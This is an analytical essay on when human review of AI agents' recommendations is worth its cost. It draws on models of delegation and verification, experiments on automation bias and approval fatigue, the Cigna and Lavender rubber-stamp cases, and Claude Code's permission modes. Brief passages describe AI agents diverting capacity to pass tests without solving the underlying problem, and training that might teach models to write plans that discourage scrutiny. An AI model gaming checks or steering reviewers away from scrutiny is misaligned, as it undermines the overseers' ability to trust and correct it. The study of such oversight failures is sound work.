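The same conflict can arise inside a firm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. The employee considers only their own rewards and penalties. In the paper's main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the employer. Some checks are therefore worth making from the employer's point of view but not the employee's, even if the employee is perfectly rational and knows exactly how reliable the AI is.

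Huang and colleagues also found that behaviour can change abruptly. In their model, each extra bit of delegation is worth as much to the employee as the last, so the best choice is to delegate either everything or nothing. A slight improvement in the AI can move an employee who is bad at checking from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it unchecked. The change is more gradual if delegation becomes more burdensome the more of it someone does, which is probably true of many jobs.

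One clinician's diagnoses of 38 chest X-ray cases illustrate how real data could fill in the model. A case counted as a success only if the answers matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone succeeded in 14. Under the model, these counts imply that the clinician caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors. That estimate depends on the one-case difference between 15 and 14, so it reveals very little about clinicians in general. With the AI, the average time per case fell from 173 to 117 seconds, of which the model attributes 107 to checking. The example does show how someone could save a third of their time with an AI, spend nearly all the rest on checking, and still do slightly worse than they would alone.

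*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes skimming a review as a cost-benefit decision. If the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow review is rational even for a reviewer who means to be careful. An employer who pays for a careful review may therefore get a quick one. In the break-even rule, the employer still pays `c`, but the reviewer's incentives determine `d`.

### When should an agent stop and ask?

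An owner could have an agent work through several steps, ask for confirmation, and then continue, rather than review every step or none. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for choosing where to put those checks.

In an initial study, eight people supervised existing agents on tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. People usually looked at the final result first. If it was wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that point. Checking only at the end makes this search long and wastes a lot of the agent's work, but checking after every step is tedious, and one participant would rather have done the task personally.

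The model looks for the least time-consuming schedule between these extremes. Suppose that a task has `N` steps, that the user has confirmed everything up to step `i`, and that the next check comes after step `j`. Once the agent makes an error, all its later steps are wrong too. In slightly simplified notation, the expected time still needed is:

```
T(i, j) =  confirm
         + P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × V(j)
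         + the sum, for each m from i+1 to j, of
             P(first error is at step m)
             × [ diagnose × (m − i) + correct
                 + redo × (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1) ]

V(i)    =  the smallest T(i, j) for any j after i
V(N)    =  0
```

The user always spends time confirming the result at `j`. If every step is right, the remaining time is the time the best schedule from `j` would take. If the first error was at step `m`, the user inspects each step up to `m` and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps `m` to `j`. The calculation then continues from step `m − 1`, the last one known to be right. `V` appears on both sides because the best place for the next check depends on where the later checks go. The solver therefore starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards.

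Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a five-step task in which the agent's chances of getting each step right are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. They leave out the time to explain a correction because it doesn't affect where the checks should go. The best place for the next check is after step 2 when step 1 is next, after step 3 when step 2 is next, and after step 5 when step 3 is next. If nothing goes wrong, the user checks after the two least reliable steps and then not again until the end. The formula gives an average of 7.5 units of time for this schedule, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

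In a test of the approach, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule of intermediate checks and a single check at the end. The model's schedule reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from about 265 seconds to 229, and 39 participants (81%) preferred it. The benefit depended heavily on when the agent made its error. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, made almost no difference when it came halfway through, and added 4.5% when it came near the end.

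This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks can save time when an agent often makes mistakes. The simulated agent got 87.5% to 93% of its steps right, so most of its runs would have contained an error. In a separate simulation of a 16-step task, the model placed checks after nearly every step when per-step accuracy was 70% or lower, but only one check, at the end, when it was 99%. Even at 99%, about one run in seven would contain an error.

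A single check at the end is enough only if the user can undo whatever the agent has done. The model measures only the user's time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, which is reasonable for a shopping cart before payment. But if the fourth of 16 steps emails a confidential file to a competitor, a check after the last step comes too late to stop it. The model also assumes that people notice every error when they check, but in the first study they failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials.

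Accounting for irreversible losses would greatly change the schedule. In the 16-step simulation, a confirmation took 10 seconds, which costs about eight cents at $30 an hour. If a step has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible $500 loss, a perfect check just before it would prevent $5 of expected harm, yet the time-saving schedule might skip it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing permanently deleted files and emails sent to the wrong person, and suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly recommends focusing attention before changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where an action affects people other than the one who delegated it.

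The model can't show when to stop reviewing altogether, because it requires a final confirmation before any task counts as finished. An owner using it to save time would still review every task once. The break-even rule doesn't require this confirmation, so an owner who follows it may drop the final check too.

### Cheap to do, expensive to check

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu apply similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect the cost of having AI do a task to fall quickly as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result stays high because it depends on scarce human experience. In the simple version of their model, tasks run from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest:

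```
cost to automate task i  =  i / K
cost to verify task i    =  wage × feedback delay / experience
```

`K` combines computing power with the knowledge that AI can use. The feedback delay is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good. It is a fraction of a second for a programming error that a computer rejects, and years for an investment in a start-up. A longer delay raises the cost of human review even if the inspection is quick, because the person who approves the work stays responsible for it until the outcome is clear.

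A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than a human wage, and can afford to verify it if the cost is within a certain budget. This divides work into four zones, shown here with an illustrative task in each:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: code that software can test in seconds | Runaway risk zone: investment advice that nobody can judge for ten years |
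| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: mending a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: negotiating a peace settlement |

Suppose that AI can cheaply do 40% of all tasks and that people can afford to verify half of the tasks of every kind. Then 20% of tasks are in the safe zone, where AI is cheap and people can afford to check its work, and 20% are in the risk zone, where AI is cheap but checking is too expensive. If `K` doubles, AI can cheaply do 80% of tasks and each zone grows to 40%, even though verification has become no harder.

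The model also includes reasons to expect verification to become harder. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, so automating junior staff's routine tasks reduces the future supply of experienced reviewers. If routine work falls by 80% and nothing replaces it as training, experience eventually falls by 80% too, and verifying a task costs five times as much at the same wage. Experts who correct an AI's output also produce data that developers can use to automate more of the experts' work.

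Unverified deployment is privately rational in this model when automation is cheaper than human labour and verification costs more than the failures that the firm itself expects to pay for. The firm chooses its verification budget `B` to minimise:

```
C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s(B)) × N
```

`C(B)` is what the firm spends on verification, `s(B)` is the share of work it verifies, and `N` is the amount of work its agents do. `τ` measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the agents' behaviour matches human intentions. `ℓ` is what the firm pays for each unit of unverified work that goes against those intentions. The firm keeps spending on verification until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in liability.

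Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents with `τ` at 0.9 and verifies 60% of their work. That leaves the harmful work of 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 agents unverified. Suppose each of those agents does $5,000 of damage, but the firm pays for only a tenth of it. Verifying 80% of the work instead would prevent $100,000 of damage and save the firm $10,000. If the extra verification costs $50,000, the firm would lose $40,000 by doing it, although society as a whole would gain $50,000.

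Catalini and colleagues call the harmful remainder a "Trojan Horse" externality, meaning a harm that falls on people outside a transaction and is hard to notice because the work looks fine. For example, code can pass every test while containing a security flaw that nobody discovers for years. Firms have another reason to underspend on checking, which is that it produces tools and safety knowledge their competitors can use.

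In the model, improving AI has two opposing effects on a firm's incentive to verify. Agents that follow human intentions more closely reduce the incentive, just as a falling `p` does in the break-even rule. But a firm that deploys more agents has more liability at stake, which increases it. The break-even rule leaves out this second effect because it assumes the firm pays for each review separately. If a firm can buy a monitoring system once and use it for a million recommendations, deploying more agents may make verification more attractive.

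### Do owners always check too little?

The prediction that unchecked work will spread depends on how much the cost of verification can fall. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* itself describes fields where checking is much easier than doing, such as mathematics, where people can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing how the AI found it. Many practical plans also have parts that are easy to check. Software can confirm in seconds that a delivery schedule gives every driver the legally required breaks, leaving the manager only questions such as whether an important customer will accept a late delivery. It is less clear how far other AI systems could take over those questions. The paper assumes that an AI reviewer shares many of the blind spots of the AI it is checking, but doesn't estimate how many.

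The model also assumes that agents add to the economy's productive capacity only to the extent that people can verify their work, which often understates the value of unverified work. If only 0.1% of recommendations are bad, 999 out of 1,000 are useful whether or not anybody reads them. The externality could still be serious if the bad one is disastrous, but unchecked work in general needn't produce the hollow economy the paper warns of. The paper also treats wages and the growth of computing power as given, and it only sketches how firms choose their verification budgets, promising a full treatment in a later version.

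Even the claim that firms verify too little is less certain than it seems. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, modelled firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a disaster that hurts every firm. Owners can pay for verification that reduces their own agents' incentive to divert capacity.

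In this model, extra verification partly undoes its own effect. When every firm verifies more, agents do more useful work, and firms want more employees to complement that work. Competition for employees raises wages, which makes the agents' useful work less profitable. Because the agents in the model care partly about profit, diversion becomes more attractive again. Spending more on verification therefore doesn't always leave people better off. Pinter found, however, that people can benefit if all firms shift a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. So a firm may be buying too much AI for the amount of checking it does, even if more checking alone wouldn't help.

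The result doesn't apply directly to a person approving a plan. Pinter's verification changes what an agent is inclined to do, while a reviewer stops a bad recommendation after the planner has made it. Wages are also unlikely to matter much when one firm decides whether to keep one reviewer. But in both Pinter's model and Catalini and colleagues' account, the central problem is that each owner takes the risk of a common disaster as given and ignores their own contribution to it.

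The size of that contribution is mostly guesswork. Pinter asked several leading AI models for plausible values and received 12 sets of answers. Under their central assumptions, agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss would be between 0.1% and 1.3%. In two of the more pessimistic scenarios, that chance was about 68% and 83%. Pinter notes that the low diversion rates mostly reflect the AI models' own assumptions, and suggests estimating those rates next from data on what agents actually do.

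## Do people catch bad recommendations when asked to approve them?

Under the break-even rule, a human reviewer's value depends largely on the share of bad recommendations they catch. In experiments with planted bad recommendations, that share has ranged from about 5% to more than 80%. Reviewers did best when checking was their whole job and mistakes were common and easy to see. They did worst when approval requests interrupted other work and nearly all the requests were harmless.

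### Trust, silence and fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, over contrary evidence. It can cause errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite having reason to doubt it. For example, the family's budgeting program might list the grandmother's heart medicine as an unused subscription. Her son, who collects the medicine every month, might still approve the cancellation because he assumes the program has information he doesn't. Automation bias can also cause errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If the program marks two payments in red and the son examines only those, he may never read the unmarked line that cancels the home insurance.

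Errors of omission become more likely as agents ask for approval less often, because users who are contacted only in certain risky situations learn to take silence as a sign that all is well.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests, nearly all of them harmless. It doesn't require any trust in machines. A clerk who countersigns 300 expense claims a day will probably stop reading them, even if colleagues wrote every one. Automation bias, the tendency to believe a program's output without question, can affect even the first recommendation a person sees. Sending fewer requests may therefore cure fatigue, but it won't correct automation bias.

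Psychologists studied these problems in pilots and plant operators long before language models. Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it, the more a system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and awareness of the situation, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced automation bias largely to how people divide their attention, and found it in experts as well as novices. However, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) notes that earlier studies often didn't cover AI, or looked only at aviation.

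### One dangerous command

Before Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code, it tested how well people review an agent's actions (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in which they answered permission prompts as they worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Approving the command did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

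Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the dangerous command, a detection rate of 13.6% with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so approval fatigue can't explain most of the misses. The drop looks like fatigue, but it may partly reflect differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned how many prompts came before it. If people who click without reading get through more prompts, the late group would contain more of them even if nobody had tired.

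Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study also can't show whether everyone has roughly a 13.6% chance of noticing danger or whether one person in seven nearly always notices and the rest almost never do. If everyone has the same chance and their misses are independent, three reviewers in a row would stop little more than a third of dangerous commands. If one person in seven is reliable, an employer could identify those people with a test and have them do the reviewing.

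The bigger difficulty is applying the result to working programmers. The testers were handling code that wasn't theirs, and they had nothing to lose if the agent destroyed it. Their own `L` in the break-even rule was close to zero, so they had little reason to read carefully beyond professional pride or a better evaluation. Some approvals may even have been sensible, because a tester who sees a command to delete every file on a practice machine may reasonably assume that nobody needs the files.

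A developer would have more reason to read a command that could delete their own company's database, and would be more likely to recognise the database's name. But working developers also have deadlines, and most don't have an evaluator watching.

Other research suggests that stakes and expertise make a large difference. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that did and didn't find automation bias. Five that found it recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three that gave experts a task resembling their real work found much weaker evidence of it. All four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on suitable tasks. The sample is small and uneven, and several of the studies that found the bias also set harder tasks,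 such as predicting the future, so task difficulty may explain part of the difference.

Even experts can rely too much on AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which they did, especially when working slightly outside their own field, such as when an experienced developer used an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. People often use an agent because they don't know how to do something themselves.

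Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since the automated checker that outperformed the testers was part of the feature the company was about to switch on for most customers. The experiment is still worth considering because it had a large sample and a clear measure. It shows that a permission prompt can be a very poor safeguard when the person answering has little at stake. Developers working on their own projects would probably do better than 13.6%, but the study doesn't show by how much.

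It also doesn't show how well people review whole plans, which is what they have to do with a planning tool. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although many presumably reject a plan because they want something else done.

### When checking is the whole job

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of advanced AI, cites an experiment with 2,784 people as evidence of how mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias. It reports that participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the experiment, reports both effects, but its full results are less discouraging than this summary.

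The researchers recruited participants online and showed them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement attributed to an AI, such as that a company's emissions in a certain category in 2020 were 533 tonnes, and participants marked it as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without using AI, so that they could control the mistakes, which they modelled on errors that language models had made with similar tables.

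Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the others. Half could win a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 payment by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

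Participants who had to type in the right value accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to mark the suggestion. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for factors such as age and time spent. Neither score is much better than the 57% a participant would have got by marking all seven suggestions as wrong without looking.

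How many mistakes people caught depended heavily on the kind of mistake:

| Mistake in the suggestion | Share that participants caught |
|---|---|
| A slip, such as confusing two digits | 82% |
| A real value taken from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A value that broke the reporting rules | 31% |

The 31% figure is probably the best guide to how well people would review a capable planner's recommendations. Such a planner is unlikely to mix up two digits. Its errors are more likely to be ones a reviewer must understand the plan to catch, such as choosing a drug that is safe for most patients but not for this one. Participants could see the reporting rules at the bottom of every screen and still missed most violations. The researchers doubted that online workers had the background for the hardest tables, so a specialist might have done much better.

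Even 31% is more than twice the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, although the dangerous command there was supposed to be obvious. The people checking emissions had no other task, and more than half of the suggestions they were scored on were wrong. Anthropic's testers were working on a coding task and saw one bad prompt, in some cases after more than 50 others. Reviewers of most commercial planning tools will be in the same position as Anthropic's testers, because few customers would pay for a tool that was wrong half the time.

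Participants with less favourable attitudes to AI caught more of its mistakes and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes in a survey a week earlier, which fewer than half of the participants took. The attitudes may not have caused the difference, since people who distrust AI may also differ from others in many other ways. If they did cause it, the people most eager to use a planning tool may be the worst at checking its recommendations.

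The bonus made no clear difference, but the researchers suggest that it may have been too small. One participant in ten won £0.75, an average of only 7.5 pence each, so the result does little to answer the complaint that Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong. This is mild evidence against the idea that early successes lull people into trusting a machine, but three successes are very few compared with months of good advice from a planning tool.

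Neither experiment measured automation bias in the strict sense, because neither established what people would have decided without the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a better method. Researchers record a person's own judgement, then show the advice and count how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* also compared people's judgements before and after advice. It described the adviser to some people as an AI and to others as a human analyst, in otherwise identical words, which helps separate trust in machines from trust in advice generally.

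An owner deciding whether to pay a reviewer can largely ignore this distinction, because the break-even rule depends only on the detection rate, not on why the reviewer misses bad recommendations. The distinction matters more to someone trying to raise that rate. People who trust the machine too much may need reminders of its mistakes, but those reminders can backfire. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake avoided using it afterwards, even though it did better than humans overall.

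### What a high approval rate can't show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably safe, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve them by reflex. The rate alone isn't evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if the other 3% were harmful.

The approval rate depends on three unknown quantities. As before, `p` is the chance that a request is bad and `d` is the detection rate. Let `f` be the share of harmless requests that the reviewer wrongly rejects:

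```
approval rate = (1 − p) × (1 − f) + p × (1 − d)
```

The first term counts the harmless requests that the reviewer approves, and the second counts the bad ones that get through. Very different reviewers can produce the same total. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 requests are bad:

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Bad requests stopped | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and makes no mistakes | 970 | 30 | 100% |
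| Rejects 3% at random without reading | 970 | About 1 | 3% |
| Rejects 30 harmless requests that look alarming | 970 | 0 | 0% |

A falling rejection rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may be improving or the user may be checking less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who get faster while their approval rate stays the same, or who spend no more time on complicated actions than on simple ones. These are reasonable warning signs, but a reviewer who has learned where to look will also get faster.

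Measuring how often reviewers catch bad recommendations requires cases already known to be bad. Anthropic and Beck's team planted such cases, and employers can do the same. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries" and suggest that employers give reviewers who miss them a break, different work or more training.

Planted cases also have limits. Rating one reviewer accurately takes many of them, because someone who catches 18 out of 20 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The planted cases must also resemble the mistakes the planner really makes. And if real bad cases appear once in 1,000 requests but planted ones appear once in 50, the test may keep reviewers more alert than they would otherwise be.

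The alternative is to count the bad cases that complaints or accidents later reveal. This costs less, but it misses any harm that nobody notices or reports, so an organisation that relies on complaints can believe its reviewers are doing well when they are hardly reading the recommendations.

### Seconds per decision

Reviewers in an organisation often don't decide how carefully they read. Five people working eight hours a day can spend almost five minutes on each case if a machine sends them 500 a day, but less than three seconds if it sends 50,000, however conscientious they are.

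*Stuck on Suggestions* notes that some studies found people relied more on automation when short of time, while others found the opposite. But when a reviewer has three seconds for a file that takes ten minutes to read, their attitude to machines hardly matters, because they don't have time to check the recommendation.

One of the best-documented examples comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of its PXDX system, which checks whether Cigna accepts the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the system marks the claim for refusal, and a company doctor signs the refusal. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do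 50 at a time".

Doctors would spend 100 hours on 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each, and 20,000 hours at four minutes each. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. Before PXDX, processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. PXDX made it cheaper to refuse them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

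Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it for medical reasons. Cigna couldn't remove the doctor, but if the documents are accurate, it reduced the doctor's role until the review cost the company almost nothing. The law required a human in the loop but didn't ensure that anyone examined the claim, so a process with formal human approval came very close to automatic execution.

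The documents don't show how many refusals were wrong. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so appeals would reveal few of the mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna later paid.

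Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company said that the figure of 1.2 seconds was inaccurate and that its doctors sign a refusal only after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. It also argued that the system merely identifies claims that Cigna has a right to refuse. This defence has some merit, because a doctor may have little to add when a claim plainly breaks a sound rule, but in that case the doctor's signature also adds little protection.

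Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that a federal judge in California had dismissed the patients' claims for denied benefits but let them proceed with claims that Cigna failed in its duties to the people it insures and broke the state's unfair competition law. By August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers were still questioning witnesses. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027, so it may be some time before anyone establishes how long the doctors spent.

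Quotas can have the same effect when the recommendations come from people. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director who reviewed files that the company's nurses had prepared. She found mistakes such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day said her bosses didn't want to hear about the mistakes and told her to work faster. The article, which the doctors' group PNHP republished, gives a target of four minutes for deciding whether to approve treatment in advance. Day recalled colleagues saying they couldn't do the job well in that time.

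This is one former employee's account, but it suggests that people can rubber-stamp recommendations for reasons other than misplaced trust in a machine. Day didn't trust the files, but she says that catching errors slowed her down, and Cigna judged her on speed. An employer that treats every caught error as a delay will eventually be left with reviewers who catch fewer of them.

In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to choose bombing targets in Gaza. According to +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Lavender ranked Gaza's entire population by the likelihood that each person was a militant. Early in the war, according to a passage of Abraham's investigation quoted by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen a person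 or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that the human often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. Fortune (2024) wrote that the army had previously allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

Confirming that a target was male would miss most mistakes even if officers did it perfectly. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) cites the investigation's figure of a 10% error rate, which means that 100 of every 1,000 people on a list would be there by mistake. The check would catch only the women among them, and any man whom Lavender had mistaken for a militant would pass. Giving the officer two minutes for the same check wouldn't have helped that man, because a reviewer needs to look for the right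 thing as well as have enough time to find it.

The army disputed this account, saying that Lavender's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. According to The Conversation, the army said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. The AI Incident Database includes the army's statement that it "outright rejects" the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. The army had earlier acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly.

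Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis, found the two accounts at least partly compatible. The army described software that gathers information for analysts, which leaves open how carefully those analysts vetted each target. An army can require an independent examination while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on it. But the 20-second figure comes from an anonymous source describing personal practice, so it is much weaker evidence of what a typical officer did than the Cigna figure, which ProPublica took from company records, is of typical practice there. Another anonymous source, an intelligence officer quoted by Middle East Eye, said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

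Pressure on reviewers has continued to grow in military targeting. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described a system that would propose targets to American officers much faster than anyone could investigate them. Three months later, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia. This doesn't show that hurried approval caused the increase, since other things about the campaign could have changed at the same time.

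### Does using agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people get worse at reviewing agents' work the longer they rely on agents, because they get less practice at the skills that reviewing requires. When an agent does the work, its user has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider other explanations or doubt a first answer.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could create a feedback loop that makes this worse. Suppose an agent can present the same plan with three serious doubts listed, or in a confident version that is easy to skim. An alert reviewer might welcome the doubts, but a tired one will probably approve the confident version sooner. If the developer treats each approval as a success and trains the next model on it, that model will learn to write plans that discourage scrutiny, even if nobody intends it to. A developer could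 weaken this loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the plans were good.

The paper relies on other people's research to defend its position, and the evidence is uneven. The best-supported claim is that people take shortcuts when they review agents. For example, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These findings describe how developers behave now, but don't show that they were more careful before they used agents or that they have lost any of their ability to be careful.

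The evidence that skills decline is weaker. Some of it is programmers' own reports that supervising an agent is stultifying or leaves them distant from their code. The paper also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people using a language model to write essays. That difference is to be expected when a machine does the writing, and it is little evidence of whether those people could spot a dangerous command a year later.

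Anthropic's experiment doesn't show whether reviewers lose skill. The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% to 5% over a coding session, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill. If the testers were tired, a night's sleep might have restored it. Loss of skill would be much harder to reverse, because a rested reviewer would still not know what to look for.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent's user is expected to authorise steps in a complicated plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it isn't evidence that people will fail to adapt. Reviewers might also learn which mistakes a particular agent tends to make, and get better at catching those even as their general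 skills fade.

If skills do fade, it's probably because the agent does the work, whether or not anyone reviews it. Dropping the review wouldn't preserve the staff's skills, and the owner would lose whatever protection it still gave. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that people regularly do some of the work without AI.

A direct test would measure how well reviewers catch the same kinds of planted errors before and after a year of working with agents, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work by hand. An employer that planted errors and had reviewers regularly practice without AI would already be collecting much of this data.

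## How did AI products move from giving advice to acting?

Software vendors and their customers were letting software act on its recommendations without human approval long before they had language models. This happened in trading, database management and online advertising, and a different party made the decision in each field.

### Traders, databases and advertisements

In the early 1980s, the options trader Thomas Peterffy used computers to calculate what options were worth, while people on the exchange floor decided whether to trade at those prices. Christopher Steiner's 2012 book *Automate This* describes how, in 1987, Peterffy connected a computer to his firm's Nasdaq terminal so that it could send orders by itself, because it found trades faster than anyone could type them. Nasdaq objected that its rules required traders to enter orders on the terminal's keyboard, so Peterffy's team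 built a machine that pressed the keys, and nobody had to read the orders first.

Microsoft's cloud service Azure SQL Database recommends indexes, which are lookup tables that speed up some searches but take up space and slow down updates. A customer's administrator can review each recommendation, or change a setting so that the service creates the indexes itself. Microsoft's engineers reported in 2019 that the service was creating indexes automatically for a large share of databases. Choosing indexes is hard even for experts, and many customers don't employ an expert. Mistakes also do fairly little harm, because the service measures performance after each change and reverses any that make things slower. Even so, automatic index creation is off by default.

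In 2018, Google began suggesting extra versions of advertisers' search ads and gave them 14 days to review each one. After that, it ran the new version automatically unless the advertiser had rejected it or opted out. Google said that campaigns with more versions tend to perform better, though it also earns money when people click.

The economic argument is mostly about owners who decide to stop paying for review, but Google made that decision for many owners at once by changing the default.

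### From suggested text to auto mode

Programmers went from approving every line to approving almost nothing in about five years. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, showed its suggestions as grey text that entered the file only when the programmer pressed a key. Later assistants could edit files and run commands themselves. Claude Code at first asked before nearly all such actions, but it now offers several arrangements:

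| Arrangement | What the programmer approves | What goes ahead without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested text | Every insertion | Nothing |
| Manual mode | Most file edits and commands | Mainly reading and searching files |
| Standing permissions | Actions that no rule covers | Actions that the programmer has allowed in advance |
| Bypass mode | Almost nothing | Almost everything |
| Auto mode | Occasionally, an action that an automated check has blocked | Actions that pass the check |

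Many users had largely stopped approving commands before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, a share growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, even though one command for turning it on is named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

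Many of the rules were extremely broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all command-line users or only of those who had written rules, so the share of command-line users who had given the agent a way to run almost anything without asking was somewhere between about a quarter and a half.

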